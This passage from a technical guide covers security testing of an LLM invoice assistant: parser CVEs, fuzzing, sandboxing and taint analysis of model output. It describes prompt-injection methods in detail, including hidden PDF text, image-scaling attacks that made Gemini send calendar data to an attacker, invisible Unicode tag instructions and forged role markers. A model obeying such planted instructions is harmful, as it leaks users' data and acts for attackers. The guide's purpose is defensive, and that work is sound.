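*P*(result with one data set) ≤ e^ε × *P*(result with the other) + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, one record can change a probability by a factor of about 1.1, and at ε = 8 by a factor of almost 3,000. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions. The usual training method limits each example's influence on every model update, then adds random noise to hide what remains.

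#### How an audit can refute a claimed ε

A membership test can check the claim. Take the result to be "the test says that this canary was in the training data". If the canary was there, the probability of this result is the test's true positive rate. If it was not, the probability is the false positive rate. The definition then becomes

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ,

and solving for ε gives

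ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate).

Suppose a test recognises 40 percent of the planted canaries and wrongly flags 1 percent of the controls. If δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln(0.40/0.01), or about 3.7. An ε of 2 would allow a true positive rate of at most 7.4 percent at that false positive rate, so a developer's claim that ε = 2 appears to be false.

The measured rates could be partly luck, so an auditor should calculate ε from the cautious ends of their confidence intervals. Suppose the test flagged 400 of 1,000 planted canaries and 10 of 1,000 controls. The 95 percent confidence intervals put the true positive rate at no less than about 37 percent and the false positive rate at no more than about 1.8 percent, so ε is at least 3.0. This still refutes a claim of ε = 2, but not a claim of 3.5.

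This calculation treats the canaries as independent, although they usually all go through the same training run. Steinke and colleagues published a procedure for auditing a single run in 2023. The auditor should also set the score threshold for a "yes" without looking at the canaries used for the final result, since picking the threshold that shows the largest leak afterwards exaggerates the leak.

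Some recent audits express the result as a single number, μ, instead. Under this version, called Gaussian differential privacy, detecting one record must be at least as hard as telling whether a number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or an identical one centred on μ. *SnapAudit* (2025) calculates the smallest μ that fits a test's error rates, again using cautious values for both:

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(true positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(false positive rate),

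where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Rates of 40 and 1 percent give a μ of at least about 2.1 before sampling error.

#### What a clean audit leaves open

An audit gives only a lower limit on ε. If it returns 0.5 for a model with a claimed ε of 2, the claim may be true, or the test may be weak. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that better canaries, used with one auditing procedure on image models, raised the lower limit to several times what earlier work had found. The improvement was less consistent at ε = 1, where the added noise hides most of the signal.

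A large ε is also difficult to refute. To reject ε = 8, even a test that recognises every planted canary needs a false positive rate below 0.034 percent. Showing that the rate is this low takes about 9,000 controls with no false alarms, by the 3/*n* rule for tests without a failure. Few developers will run an audit that large, but they have little reason to rely on such a loose guarantee anyway.

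Only a mathematical proof about the training method, combined with a review of the code, can support a small ε. For example, the proof may assume that the program limits the influence of each letter separately. If the program limits only the average over a batch of letters, the proof does not apply, and an audit with good canaries may expose the mistake.

The developer also needs to check what counts as one record under the guarantee. If each letter is a record and a supplier's bank details appear in 20 letters, the ε for the bank details can be up to 20 times as large. Mitchell and colleagues test for this by adding the same canary several times. A guarantee about training also doesn't cover documents the assistant retrieves while answering. If it fetches customer A's price agreement from the shared store while answering customer B, the model can copy the price without having memorised anything.

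## Testing the code that prepares input for the model

Pre-processing code, such as a file parser or a tokenizer, can fail in two ways. It may contain an ordinary software flaw that lets a malformed file crash the program or run the sender's code before the model produces anything. It may also run without error but give the model something different from what a person or a filter inspected.

Ordinary flaws and mismatches need different tests. A program can easily detect a crash, so testers look for ordinary flaws by running the code on huge numbers of damaged files. A mismatch causes no crash, so testers can find it only by comparing two versions of the same document.

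### Software flaws that need no model

An application may run more parsers than its developer knows about. For example, common image libraries automatically start Ghostscript, a converter for PDFs, PostScript files and images, when a file contains PostScript, even if the file's name ends in .png or .pdf. The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate Ghostscript Sandbox-Escape RCE via Crafted File Uploads in Popular Apps* (2026) describes a flaw in Ghostscript's font-loading code that let a crafted document switch off the checks meant to stop it from running commands. The security firm pwn.ai used the flaw to run commands on servers through the upload, preview and print features of about ten applications. One was the webmail program Roundcube, which processed an attachment as soon as the recipient opened the message. The invoice assistant opens attachments even earlier, before anyone has looked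 at the message. Ghostscript's developer, Artifex, fixed the flaw on 8 September 2026, and no attacks using it had been reported by late November.

If the assistant also accepts photographs of receipts, they are often decoded by the model server, the program that loads a model and answers requests for it. vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, had a serious flaw at this step, CVE-2026-22778 (a CVE is the public identifier of one vulnerability). Versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1 responded to an invalid image with the image library's error message, which contained a memory address. Operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable addresses so that an attacker who can corrupt memory doesn't know where to aim. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the leaked address cut the number of possibilities from 4 billion to about 8. An attacker could combine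 the leak with a separate flaw in another project's JPEG 2000 decoder to run code on the server. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the result critical because the attacker needs neither an account nor any action by a user. Testers should therefore check that an application rejects bad files and read the error messages it returns.

Other flaws let a sender use up the server's memory. vLLM limited audio uploads to 25 megabytes, but version 0.22.0 read the whole upload into memory before checking its size (Red Hat Bugzilla, 2026). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5497* describes a video loader with no limit on the number of frames. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, reports that vLLM's code for the Nemotron-VL model family changed the image library's pixel limit for the whole program, which let anyone who could reach the server exhaust its memory. A test of a single function could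 easily miss this last fault, because the function may be correct while another module changes the limit, so the tester has to send oversized files to the complete running server.

#### Slow patterns in text cleaning

After parsing, the cleaning step often uses regular expressions, which are patterns that describe text to find or replace. Some patterns are very slow on certain strings because each time one way of dividing the string fails to match, the matching program goes back and tries another. A pattern with two parts of flexible length may need about *n*²/2 tries on a string of *n* characters, which is 500,000 for 1,000 characters and 5 billion for 100,000. One long line can therefore tie up a processor.

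Transformers, Hugging Face's popular library for running language models, contained a slow text-matching pattern. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-5197 Detail* (2025), a crafted string could make it consume excessive processor time, and version 4.53.0 fixed the flaw. The library applied the pattern to the names of a model's weights when converting the model from one format to another, so the text of an invoice would never have reached it. The risk was greater for a company that converted model files from strangers. Ma and colleagues class this flaw among those that an attacker can trigger without involving the model.

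The same release fixed a pattern that did process input text. GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2025-6051* (2025) describes how long sequences of digits could slow down the library's code for normalising numbers, which text-to-speech programs use. An invoice assistant that read account numbers aloud might have passed a supplier's digits to that code. A tester therefore needs to check whether untrusted text can reach the faulty function before deciding how urgent an advisory is.

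#### Templates that run code

A prompt template can be a small program, because many template engines evaluate expressions written in the template as well as filling in its gaps. GitHub Advisory Database's *Spacy-LLM Server-Side Template Injection (SSTI) vulnerability* (2025) concerns spacy-llm, which adds language models to the text-processing library spaCy. In version 0.7.2, an attacker who could write to the template field could run any code on the computer. Version 0.7.3 fixed this.

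The invoice assistant is safe from this kind of attack as long as its template stays fixed and the invoice only fills a placeholder, because the engine then inserts the invoice's text without evaluating it. It is vulnerable if the developer pastes the invoice into the template before giving it to the engine, or if customers can edit the template. A tester can check this by entering a harmless arithmetic expression, written in the template language, into each field that a stranger controls. If the result of the calculation appears in the prompt, the engine is evaluating the stranger's text.

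#### Data that the model server unpacks

vLLM can also accept prompt embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The sender packs these numbers into a file and the server unpacks them, a step that programmers call deserialization. GitHub Advisory Database's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025) describes a flaw in this step in versions from 0.10.2, which the AXION Security Research Team discovered.

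The flaw involved sparse arrays, which save space by listing only the non-zero numbers and their positions. vLLM checked the type of the numbers but not whether each position lay inside the array. When it expanded the array to full size, an invalid position could make it write outside the memory reserved for the data. This could crash the server and might let the sender run code. The developers already used the restricted loading mode of PyTorch, the library that read the file, but PyTorch does not check positions by default, to save time.

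The first repair, in vLLM 0.11.1, only turned prompt embeddings off by default. GitHub Advisory Database's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164* (2026) warns that an attacker could still crash any server whose owner had turned them on. Version 0.13.0 added the missing check. In July 2026, GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) reported another way to crash vLLM with prompt embeddings. A supplier who can only e-mail PDFs can't send embeddings, but an intruder on the company's network might be able to. After a repair, the tester should rerun the malformed input with the optional feature turned on.

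A flaw in the model server can expose every request it handles. In November 2026, an intruder used a flaw in SGLang, another open-source model server, to run code on a machine belonging to NEAR AI, a company that hosts models. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder could have observed requests in progress on that machine, including those in a confidential mode. This mode uses hardware to shield data from the computer's operator, but the hardware can't protect data from a flaw in the software processing it. The intruder also reached an internal system and downloaded account details for about 100 users.

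### When the model receives something different

#### PDF text and the page on the screen

A PDF contains commands for drawing a page. A text extractor reads the text in those commands without rendering the page, so its output can differ from what a person sees. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) provides pairs of documents for measuring this difference. Each pair contains an ordinary PDF and a copy that should look just as harmless but has hidden instructions on every page. The hidden text may be white, tiny, faint or outside the visible area.

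*PhantomLint* (2025) presents a detector for hidden prompts and reports that text outside a page's boundary still reached ChatGPT. The paper argues that a detector should not depend on any particular way of hiding text, because there are so many. A rule that rejects white text, for example, will miss black text underneath a picture.

A PDF can also mislead the model without any hidden text. Its fonts contain tables that link each drawn shape to a character. If a table is wrong, the clerk may see one amount while the extractor returns another. A filter for suspicious instructions won't catch the false amount, because it looks like any other amount. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) studies the wider problem of extracted text that doesn't match the page a user inspected.

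#### Image resizing

Applications often shrink large images before giving them to a model. The resizing code calculates each pixel of the small copy from one or more pixels of the original. Someone who knows the calculation can make an image with words that are readable only in the small copy.

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrates this on Google's Gemini command-line tool, the Gemini web interface, Google Assistant and several other products. In the command-line test, a harmless-looking picture made the model send a user's calendar data to an attacker's e-mail address. The theft also depended on the connected tool service's default setting, which was to approve every tool call without asking the user. The fault was especially hard to notice in Google's Vertex AI Studio, because the screen showed the full-size image while the model received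 the small one.

Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the dimensions of uploads and avoid resizing images, rather than rely on finding a resizing method that resists the attack. Developers who do resize images should show users the exact image that the model receives. The strongest protection is to require a person's explicit confirmation before text in an image can lead to a sensitive tool call.

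The model and a person can also see different versions of an image without an attack. OSV's *CVE-2026-12491* (2026) describes how vLLM mishandled transparent pixels and the rotation data in photographs before version 0.24.0. A phone may store a photograph of a receipt sideways, with rotation data that other programs use to display it upright. The clerk sees the receipt upright, but the model may receive it sideways and misread the total.

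#### Invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a block of "tag" characters that mirror ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation but are invisible in almost every font. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), security researchers have documented since 2024 that several leading models follow instructions written in these characters.

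A cleaning step that deletes only a few well-known invisible characters will miss most of the rest. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports a test of all 235 characters in Unicode's "control" and "format" categories. It found that 130 of them had no visible effect in a terminal, a text document or a spreadsheet file. Other programs may display some of these 130, so looking at text on a screen is not a reliable check. Standard Unicode normalisation, which replaces equivalent characters with a single form, doesn't remove Unicode's tag characters.

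Deleting every invisible character would damage legitimate text. Persian and several Indian languages use invisible characters to control how letters join, and many emoji depend on them too. An amount or a bank account number doesn't need them, however. The invoice assistant can allow only digits and a few punctuation marks in the amount, and apply a looser rule to the supplier's message.

Whether hidden characters affect the answer depends on the model. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tests this by adding an invisible instruction to a visible question. In some runs the system prompt includes directions for decoding the instruction, and in others it gives no hint. The runs without a hint are closest to the invoice assistant, whose developer would have no reason to explain the encoding. Even if the current model ignores such text, its replacement may not, so removing the characters is safer than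 relying on the model.

#### Forged role markers

Control tokens separate the developer's text from the user's text and from documents. A supplier who gets one into the prompt through an invoice can make part of that invoice look like the developer's instructions.

Some developers build prompts with template engines designed for web pages, such as Handlebars. By default, Handlebars replaces angle brackets and a few other characters in inserted text with codes, so that browsers don't treat the text as HTML. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) tests whether this replacement also protects prompts. The replacement can break up markers that contain angle brackets, but it doesn't change markers that use only square brackets. It can also damage legitimate text. For example, the ampersand in "Smith & Sons" becomes `&amp;`, so the supplier's name may no longer match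 the database.

The tokenizer is a better place to prevent forgery. Many tokenizers have a setting that treats the text of control tokens as ordinary characters. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) tested this setting on the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. The setting covers only tokens that a model's configuration labels "special", and some configurations don't label the tokens that mark tool calls and their results this way. In four models, an attacker could also still write a working role marker. The developer of the invoice assistant therefore can't assume that turning on the setting prevents all forgery.

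*Nameless Tokenization* (2026) proposes a stricter separation. The program first fills the template with placeholders and identifies the markers that come from the template. It converts only these into control tokens and encodes all remaining text, including the invoice, with a tokenizer that cannot produce control tokens. The model still receives every character of the invoice. The method prevents forged markers, but it has no effect on an injection in plain language and doesn't cover callers who send token numbers directly to the server.

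### Fuzzing and resource limits

Fuzzing means automatically feeding a program many malformed inputs to find crashes and other faults. A fuzzer for the PDF parser might start with fifty real invoices, change some bytes in one of them, run the parser on it and record any crash, long delay or surge in memory use. It repeats this, often millions of times. Developers usually add checks called sanitizers, which stop the program when it uses memory incorrectly. Without them, the parser might corrupt its memory and still return normal-looking text.

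Purely random changes can miss faults that need a precise value. If a fault appears only when a four-byte field contains one particular number, random guessing takes about 4.3 billion tries on average, or 50 days at 1,000 tries a second. Most modern fuzzers therefore record which parts of the program each input reaches. They keep any input that reaches a new part and make further changes to it. If the program checks the four bytes one at a time, the fuzzer can find them separately, in about 256 tries each once it is changing the right byte.

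PDFs usually compress their contents, and most changes to compressed bytes produce a file that the parser rejects at once. The fuzzer should therefore change the uncompressed contents before recompressing them. It should also produce some badly damaged files, because the code that tries to repair broken PDFs can have flaws too.

Unusual but valid inputs can also cause failures. *vLLM is vulnerable to DoS in Idefics3 vision models via image payload* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) describes how a one-pixel image could crash a server running one type of vision model. The image processor confused the image's height and width with its colour channels and calculated that there should be 17 pieces of image data when there were only 9. The resulting error stopped the server, so one request could interrupt the service for everyone. Version 0.12.0 fixed the flaw, which a test of the smallest permitted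 image size would have revealed. One-pixel images are common in ordinary email because many newsletters use them to record when someone opens the message. If the invoice assistant had passed these images to an affected server, a supplier could have crashed it by accident.

Slow regular expressions don't cause a crash, so the fuzzer also needs a time limit. A more direct test is to run each expression on strings of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 characters. If the time roughly doubles at each step, the expression is probably safe on text of that kind. If it quadruples, the time grows with the square of the length, and the developer should rewrite the expression or shorten the text before using it.

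The application itself should also check an upload's size while receiving it and stop at the limit, which would have prevented the fault in vLLM's audio code. Because a small compressed file can expand to many gigabytes, the invoice assistant also needs limits on the number of pages, the dimensions of each image, the amount of extracted text, and the total time and memory for each invoice. The tester should try values just below and just above every limit, then send many permitted files at once to see whether they exhaust the server's resources.

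#### What fuzzing cannot find

A fuzzer finds only the faults that its checks can detect. Unless the tester adds checks for them, it will miss a parser that extracts hidden text, a resizer that reveals new words, a tokenizer that accepts a forged marker or a template engine that evaluates a supplier's text, because the program finishes normally in each case.

Fuzzing results also depend on the configuration. A fuzzer that tests vLLM with prompt embeddings switched off can't find a flaw in the code that unpacks them. Fuzzing the PDF library alone won't reveal that another library passes certain files to Ghostscript. Testers can measure which parts of the code the fuzzer has reached, but even code that it has run thousands of times may fail on an untested value.

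A run without crashes is also weak evidence that an attack is unlikely. If a fuzzer tries 10 million files and finds nothing, then by the 3/*n* rule, probably fewer than about 1 in 3 million files from the same random process would cause a crash. But a dishonest supplier doesn't pick files at random, and can study the parser's public source code to find a file that crashes it.

### Comparing and logging the model's input

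To find mismatches in a PDF, a tester can turn each page into an image, read the image with optical character recognition (OCR), and compare the result with the extracted text. This covers white text, text outside the page and false font tables without a separate rule for each. The tester should check the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and the bank account number most closely, because a single changed digit there can matter more than a missing paragraph elsewhere.

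The two versions will never match perfectly, because OCR confuses similar characters and a text extractor may read the columns of a table in a different order. Hidden text can also be legitimate. Many scanners place an invisible layer of text over the picture of a page so that people can search it, and a rule that rejects all invisible text would reject these invoices. For scanned pages, it is more useful to check whether the invisible layer agrees with the visible words.

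The developer has to measure false alarms as well as missed attacks. Pairs of original and altered files, like those in *CrackedPDFs*, work well for this because the detector should accept the original and flag the altered copy. If 1 percent of honest invoices trigger an alarm and the company receives 2,000 a month, the clerk will have to check about 20 extra invoices by hand each month. That false alarm rate may be acceptable for an invoice assistant, but not for a service that processes millions of pages.

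Another option is to give the model only the OCR text, so that its input comes from the page as displayed. This removes text that is off the page or underneath a picture. But OCR software may still read faint or tiny words that a person would overlook, and it may misread an amount that the extractor would have copied correctly. Sending the page image to a vision model has the same limits, and resizing the image may introduce another difference between what a person sees and what the model receives.

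Testers also need a log of exactly what the model received, including the final sequence of token numbers and the resized images. A log of the invoice's text before the template and tokenizer process it won't show a forged control token. If the company uses a commercial model service, the developer can usually log only the request the application sent, because the provider runs the tokenizer and may resize images. These logs contain suppliers' private data, so the company should restrict access to them and delete them on a fixed schedule.

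Filters have a similar problem. If invisible characters break up a suspicious phrase in the invoice, a filter may miss it, and a later step that removes those characters may restore the phrase. The filter should run after all other changes to the text, and on the same copy that goes to the model.

Forged markers are easier to test for, because every model has a fixed list of control tokens. The tester puts the text of each control token into an ordinary invoice and checks the resulting token IDs. The prompt should contain the same control tokens, in the same order, as it does with a harmless invoice. Any extra control token means that a supplier can forge a marker. This test gives the same result every time and can cover the whole list in seconds, whereas a test of the model's replies gives only a success rate.

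### Running the parser in a sandbox

Testing won't find every flaw in a PDF parser, so the developer should also limit the damage a flaw can cause by running the parser in a sandbox, a restricted environment where a program can reach only what its task requires. The invoice assistant's parser only needs to read one file and return its text, so the sandbox should block its access to the network, the database password and other suppliers' invoices. The operating system can stop the parser if it exceeds a time or memory limit, and a fresh copy can process the next file.

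These restrictions have to come from outside the parser. Ghostscript enforced its own checks, so a memory error in the program was enough to switch them off. In pwn.ai's demonstrations, the commands ran under the low-privilege account that converted the files, so the potential harm depended on what that account could reach. If the invoice assistant runs its parser under the same account as the rest of the application, commands from a malicious PDF could reach the supplier database.

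A tester can check a sandbox without a real exploit by temporarily replacing the parser with a harmless test program. The program tries to open a network connection, read another invoice, start a second program and use too much memory. All attempts should fail. The test shows what an attacker could do after taking control of the parser, whichever flaw made that possible, although it doesn't cover flaws in the sandbox itself.

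Ghostscript still needs to be updated. The Hacker News points out that updating a server's operating system doesn't replace a separate copy of Ghostscript inside a container or application, and in November 2026 several Linux distributions still had no fixed version. The tester should check the version of the copy that processes the invoices, not just the one the operating system lists.

A sandbox does not prevent mismatches. A parser that stays within every restriction can still return hidden instructions or a false amount, so the rest of the application has to treat the parser's output as text written by the supplier.

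### A test plan for the invoice assistant's PDF step

The table applies these methods to the PDF step and the code that prepares its text. The numerical limits are examples, and a developer should base the real ones on the company's ordinary invoices.

| Test | Input | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Millions of altered copies of valid invoices | Text or a clean rejection, with no crash or memory error |
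| Resource limits | Files just above the limits of 20 megabytes and 100 pages, and small files that expand greatly | Rejection within 10 seconds, using less than 500 megabytes of memory |
| File type | PostScript and image files with names ending in .pdf | Rejection before any other converter starts |
| Displayed text | Pairs of invoices, one honest and one altered | A warning for the altered invoice only |
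| Invisible characters | Each of the 235 control and format characters, in every field | Only characters that the field permits reach the model |
| Role markers | The text of every control token that the model uses | No additional control tokens in the model's input |
| Error messages | Damaged files of every accepted type | No memory addresses, file paths or passwords in the reply |
| Sandbox | A test program in place of the parser | No access to the network, the database or other invoices |

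The tester should run the fuzzer on the PDF parser alone, where it can try many files quickly, and then e-mail a smaller sample through the complete application. The sample may expose faults in how the components work together. For example, the parser may correctly reject a damaged PDF, but the mail program may then resend it every minute and block the invoices behind it.

The assistant should send any invoice that fails the text comparison to the clerk, with the displayed and extracted versions side by side. Rejecting the invoice automatically could leave an honest supplier unpaid because of an unusual font, and asking the model which version is correct would expose it to the hidden text.

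All of these tests except the long fuzzing run are quick enough to repeat after every code change, and none needs the model to produce an answer. A new version of the PDF library calls for both more fuzzing and the text comparison, because it may fix a crash but also start extracting hidden text that the old version skipped.

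## Testing the code that acts on model output

Anyone who can influence a model's input can influence its output. When the invoice assistant's model returns a supplier's name, it has usually copied the name from a PDF the supplier wrote. The code that receives the name should therefore handle it like text a stranger typed into a web form, even though it comes from a service the developer chose.

Code that acts on model output needs testing even if the application filters its input. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) studies applications that run code written by a model. It points out that many differently worded requests can lead a model to write the same code, so harmful requests are very hard to block by their wording. It is easier to control the few dangerous operations that the output can reach, such as running a database command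 or opening a file.

### Tracing an invoice to a database query

Taint analysis traces untrusted data through code to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation, called a sink. An analysis tool marks the data as tainted where it enters, called the source, and marks every variable computed from it. The tool removes the mark only when the data goes through a sanitizer, code that makes it safe for a particular sink.

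One path through the invoice assistant looks like this:

1. The PDF parser returns the invoice's text, which is tainted because the sender wrote it.
2. The template joins this text to the system prompt, so the whole prompt is tainted.
3. The program sends the prompt to the model and receives an answer.
4. The output parser takes the supplier's name from the answer.
5. The program pastes the name into an SQL command and sends it to the database, which is the sink.

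An ordinary tool may stop tracking the invoice's content at step 3. It follows assignments and function calls, but no line of the program copies the invoice into the answer, because that happens inside the model. To fix this, the tester can declare the model's answer to be a source too. The tool will then report a path from the answer to the SQL command until the developer switches to a parameterised query.

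A sanitizer that protects one sink may not protect another. For example, escaping angle brackets in the supplier's name protects a web page, but the name can still change an SQL command. Converting the amount to a number makes it safe for both sinks, but the number may still be false. Taint analysis can't detect that error, because it only looks for places where a program could treat data as instructions.

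Some tools track the model's input instead. Psalm, a checker for PHP code, has a rule called *TaintedLlmPrompt* that reports when a user's input can reach a prompt. The invoice assistant would always trigger such a warning because its purpose is to read strangers' invoices, so its tester learns more by tracing where the model's answers go.

### Published flaws that need the model

The 41 vulnerabilities that Ma and colleagues found to require a model show which sinks matter in practice. Five researchers labelled each case independently, and they excluded any without enough evidence that the model was necessary. The table lists the five types, each with a comparable fault in the invoice assistant. The last column shows how many of each type the best system repaired in an experiment with AI programming agents.

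| What the program does with the output | Flaws | Comparable fault in the invoice assistant | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs it as code or evaluates it as an expression | 20 | Runs a formula that the model wrote to add up an invoice | 15 |
| Runs it as a database query | 7 | Runs a search that the model wrote to find a supplier | 2 |
| Lets it choose a tool or the tool's arguments | 7 | Changes a bank account because the model requested it | 2 |
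| Displays it | 4 | Shows the draft reply as unfiltered HTML | 1 |
| Parses it or passes it to other code | 3 | Evaluates part of a tool call while reading it | 2 |

Of the 41 flaws, 21 (51.2 percent) are rated critical, the highest severity. The paper's abstract and body differ on how far this exceeds the share among other vulnerabilities, but the gap is large in both. The high share makes sense because 27 of the 41 are injection or code execution weaknesses, which often let an attacker take over a program.

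LangChain, a popular library for building LLM applications, had an early flaw of this kind, CVE-2023-29374. Models were poor at arithmetic, so LangChain's math chain had the model turn a question into code and then ran the code. An attacker could write a question that made the chain run code the attacker had chosen.

Two years later, the agent library Langroid had a similar but less obvious fault (CVE-2025-46725). One of its agents answered questions about documents by having the model fill in a query plan, which included a field for a calculation. Langroid passed this field to an expression-evaluating function from a data-analysis library, which could let an attacker run commands on the computer. A reviewer looking only for functions meant to run programs might overlook this one, which is meant for calculations on tables.

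The model server vLLM had a flaw in the parser that reads tool calls from Qwen3-Coder models (CVE-2025-9141). An attacker who influenced the model's output could run code on the server through the parser, so a later check on which tools the model may use would not have stopped the attack. Model families use different formats for tool calls and may need different parsers, so a developer can introduce a flaw like this by switching models, without changing the application's code.

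#### Repairs that solve half the problem

In the repair experiment, Ma and colleagues combined five programming agents with four models. A repair counted only if the program still built, every test attack failed and the ordinary functions still worked. On average, the 20 combinations repaired 25.8 percent of the 41 flaws that need the model, 10.8 points below the rate for the 75 other flaws in the same collection. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41. GPT-5.2-Codex is about a year old, so current models may do better.

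The model's involvement may make a flaw harder to repair, but this is less certain. The odds of a successful repair were 42 percent lower for flaws that need the model, but only 22 percent lower after adjusting for all the other factors, including severity, programming language and year. The developers' own fixes for these flaws were also longer, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14 for other flaws.

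Many of the failed repairs partly worked. Depending on the agent, 27 to 44 percent of the failures left at least one attack working, and another 11 to 25 percent blocked the attacks but broke an ordinary function.

This happened with a flaw in LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to data (CVE-2024-12911). The library ran SQL written by the model, and one type of command could create files on the computer. The agent added a filter for dangerous keywords, which also rejected harmless queries containing those words. LlamaIndex's developers instead used a database feature that blocks the dangerous action however the query is worded.

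In ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat program that displayed the model's HTML without cleaning it, the agent's repair covered one route to the screen but missed another. The developers' official fix cleaned the HTML at the last step before display, which every message passes through. Both official fixes apply at the point where the output is used, so they don't depend on recognising every form of hostile output.

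### Tools that search for these flaws

Liu, Deng and colleagues built LLMSmith, one of the first automated detectors. It searches source code for chains of function calls that lead from a function offered to developers to one that runs code. It helped them find 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks for building LLM applications, and the frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of them. The researchers then tested 51 applications that seemed to use the affected functions and successfully attacked 17, or a third. The rate among all LLM applications could be much lower, because the researchers tested only applications they already suspected were vulnerable.

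A call chain shows that one function can reach another, but not that untrusted data can pass between them. In a later comparison on 20 popular open-source agents, LLMSmith reported 342 vulnerabilities, of which only 10 were real.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* to test AgentFuzz, a fuzzer that runs the agent instead of only reading its code. Changing random bytes, as a PDF fuzzer does, is of little use against a program that expects requests in ordinary language. AgentFuzz locates the sinks and the functions that lead to them. A language model reads the names of those functions and writes a request that should make the agent use them. AgentFuzz then runs the agent, measures how close the run came to the sink and revises the request. If a condition in the code blocks the way, the fuzzer calculates a value that satisfies it. It reports a flaw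 only when a harmless test value reaches the sink.

AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of the 20 agents, with no false alarms. It used an average of about 3.5 hours of processor time per agent, and at most about $7 in model fees.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 83 of the sinks that AgentFuzz had not flagged and found one real flaw. If the same rate holds for the roughly 800 unflagged sinks, AgentFuzz missed about ten flaws, though an estimate from a single case is very rough. In the missed case, the agent stored the hostile text during one exchange and passed it to the sink in the next. The invoice assistant keeps old letters in a retrieval store, so its tester should also send pairs of invoices in which the second causes the assistant to fetch the first.

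Many of the agents' developers had relied on the prompt for protection, for example by telling the model to reject risky requests, where they could have checked in code. All 34 flaws were exploitable, and for 14 of them a realistic attack needed a prompt injection to get past the model's refusals or its instructions.

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns to analysing code without running it, but traces data instead of function calls. It treats the answers from 97 known model interfaces as sources and follows them to 236 sinks. A language model finds functions in which developers have wrapped a model interface, and discards paths where no outsider can influence the prompt or where the program already makes the answer safe.

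Of 35 known vulnerabilities, TaintP2X found 27, LLMSmith 17 and AgentFuzz 7, but AgentFuzz could analyse only 12 of them. TaintP2X found 10 of those 12, and AgentFuzz found the other two. Testers who run both kinds of tool will therefore find more vulnerabilities than with either alone.

He and colleagues also scanned 4,772 public code repositories. Taint analysis without the model's review flagged 263 possible flaws, of which the researchers judged 95 to be real. Adding the review cut false alarms from 168 to 36, but it also cut correct findings from 95 to 78. The researchers reported 40 flaws to developers, who had confirmed 7 by the time of publication. The other flaws may still be real, but the evidence for them is the researchers' own judgement.

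Some of the flawed programs checked the model's output inadequately. gpt-engineer, a tool that edits code, checked that a file path began with the permitted folder before working out where the path led, so a path could pass the check and still lead outside the folder. An invoice assistant that used the supplier's name as a file name could make the same mistake. An add-on for ComfyUI, a program for building AI workflows, blocked a list of forbidden functions, but functions missing from the list could do the same damage.

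None of these tools fits the invoice assistant perfectly. TaintP2X reads only Python and can lose track of data when a program chooses which functions to call while running. AgentFuzz sends requests as a user would, so the tester would have to put its requests into PDFs. The tools look mainly for code execution, database queries, file access and network requests. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes a separate fuzzer for requests that make an agent use too much memory or other resources, which found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 popular agents.

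### Replacing the model with recorded output

A live model is an unreliable way to produce outputs that a tester already knows are dangerous. An attack that rarely works may take hundreds of attempts to produce such an output once. After an update, the model may stop producing it even though the code that handles it is still flawed.

A small program can instead take the model's place and return a recorded answer. The test then gives the same result every time, so it needs only one run, and it incurs no model fees. Ma and colleagues tested their repairs this way. They kept a hostile test case only if it triggered the flaw in the old version and the official fix stopped it. They also wrote variants of each published attack, because a poor repair may block only the published version. Their full set covers 116 vulnerabilities, with 429 security tests and 411 tests of ordinary functions.

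The next table lists recordings for the invoice assistant.

| Recorded answer from the model | Required result |
|---|---|
| A supplier's name with punctuation that has a special meaning in SQL | The database looks for exactly that name |
| The name of a real supplier, "Select Valves & Sons" | The database finds the supplier, and the page shows the name correctly |
| A draft with a script and a picture from an outside address | The script does not run, and the browser requests nothing |
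| A file name that leads outside the invoice folder | The program writes no file |
| Words where the amount should be | The invoice goes to the clerk |
| A tool call with a missing, extra or unknown argument | The program rejects the call without guessing what it meant |
| A very long answer, or tool calls that never stop | The program stops at a fixed limit |

"Select Valves & Sons" is harmless, but it contains an SQL keyword and a character with a special meaning in HTML. A developer who tried to fix the database step with a keyword filter would fail this test, as the agent that worked on LlamaIndex would have.

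The recording should replace the model's raw response, before any other code processes it. If the tester instead inserts a supplier's name after the output parser, the test skips the parser and would miss a flaw like the one in vLLM. A company that runs its own model server should feed the recording into the server's parser too.

The regression suite of successful attacks is a good source of recordings if the tester also saves the model's answer to each attack. The recordings need updating when the tools or the answer format change, because an old one may then fail for the wrong reason, such as a missing field. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that recorded variants can't cover everything a model might write. A fuzzer can cover more by altering valid answers and sending thousands of the altered versions through the output parser.

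### Tests that assume the model is already deceived

A tester can also replace the model with a program that tries to misuse every tool it can reach. Like the test program that replaced the parser in the sandbox, this program shows how much damage an attacker could do after a fully successful attack. The result still holds if the company changes models but keeps the same tools and surrounding code.

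#### Permissions

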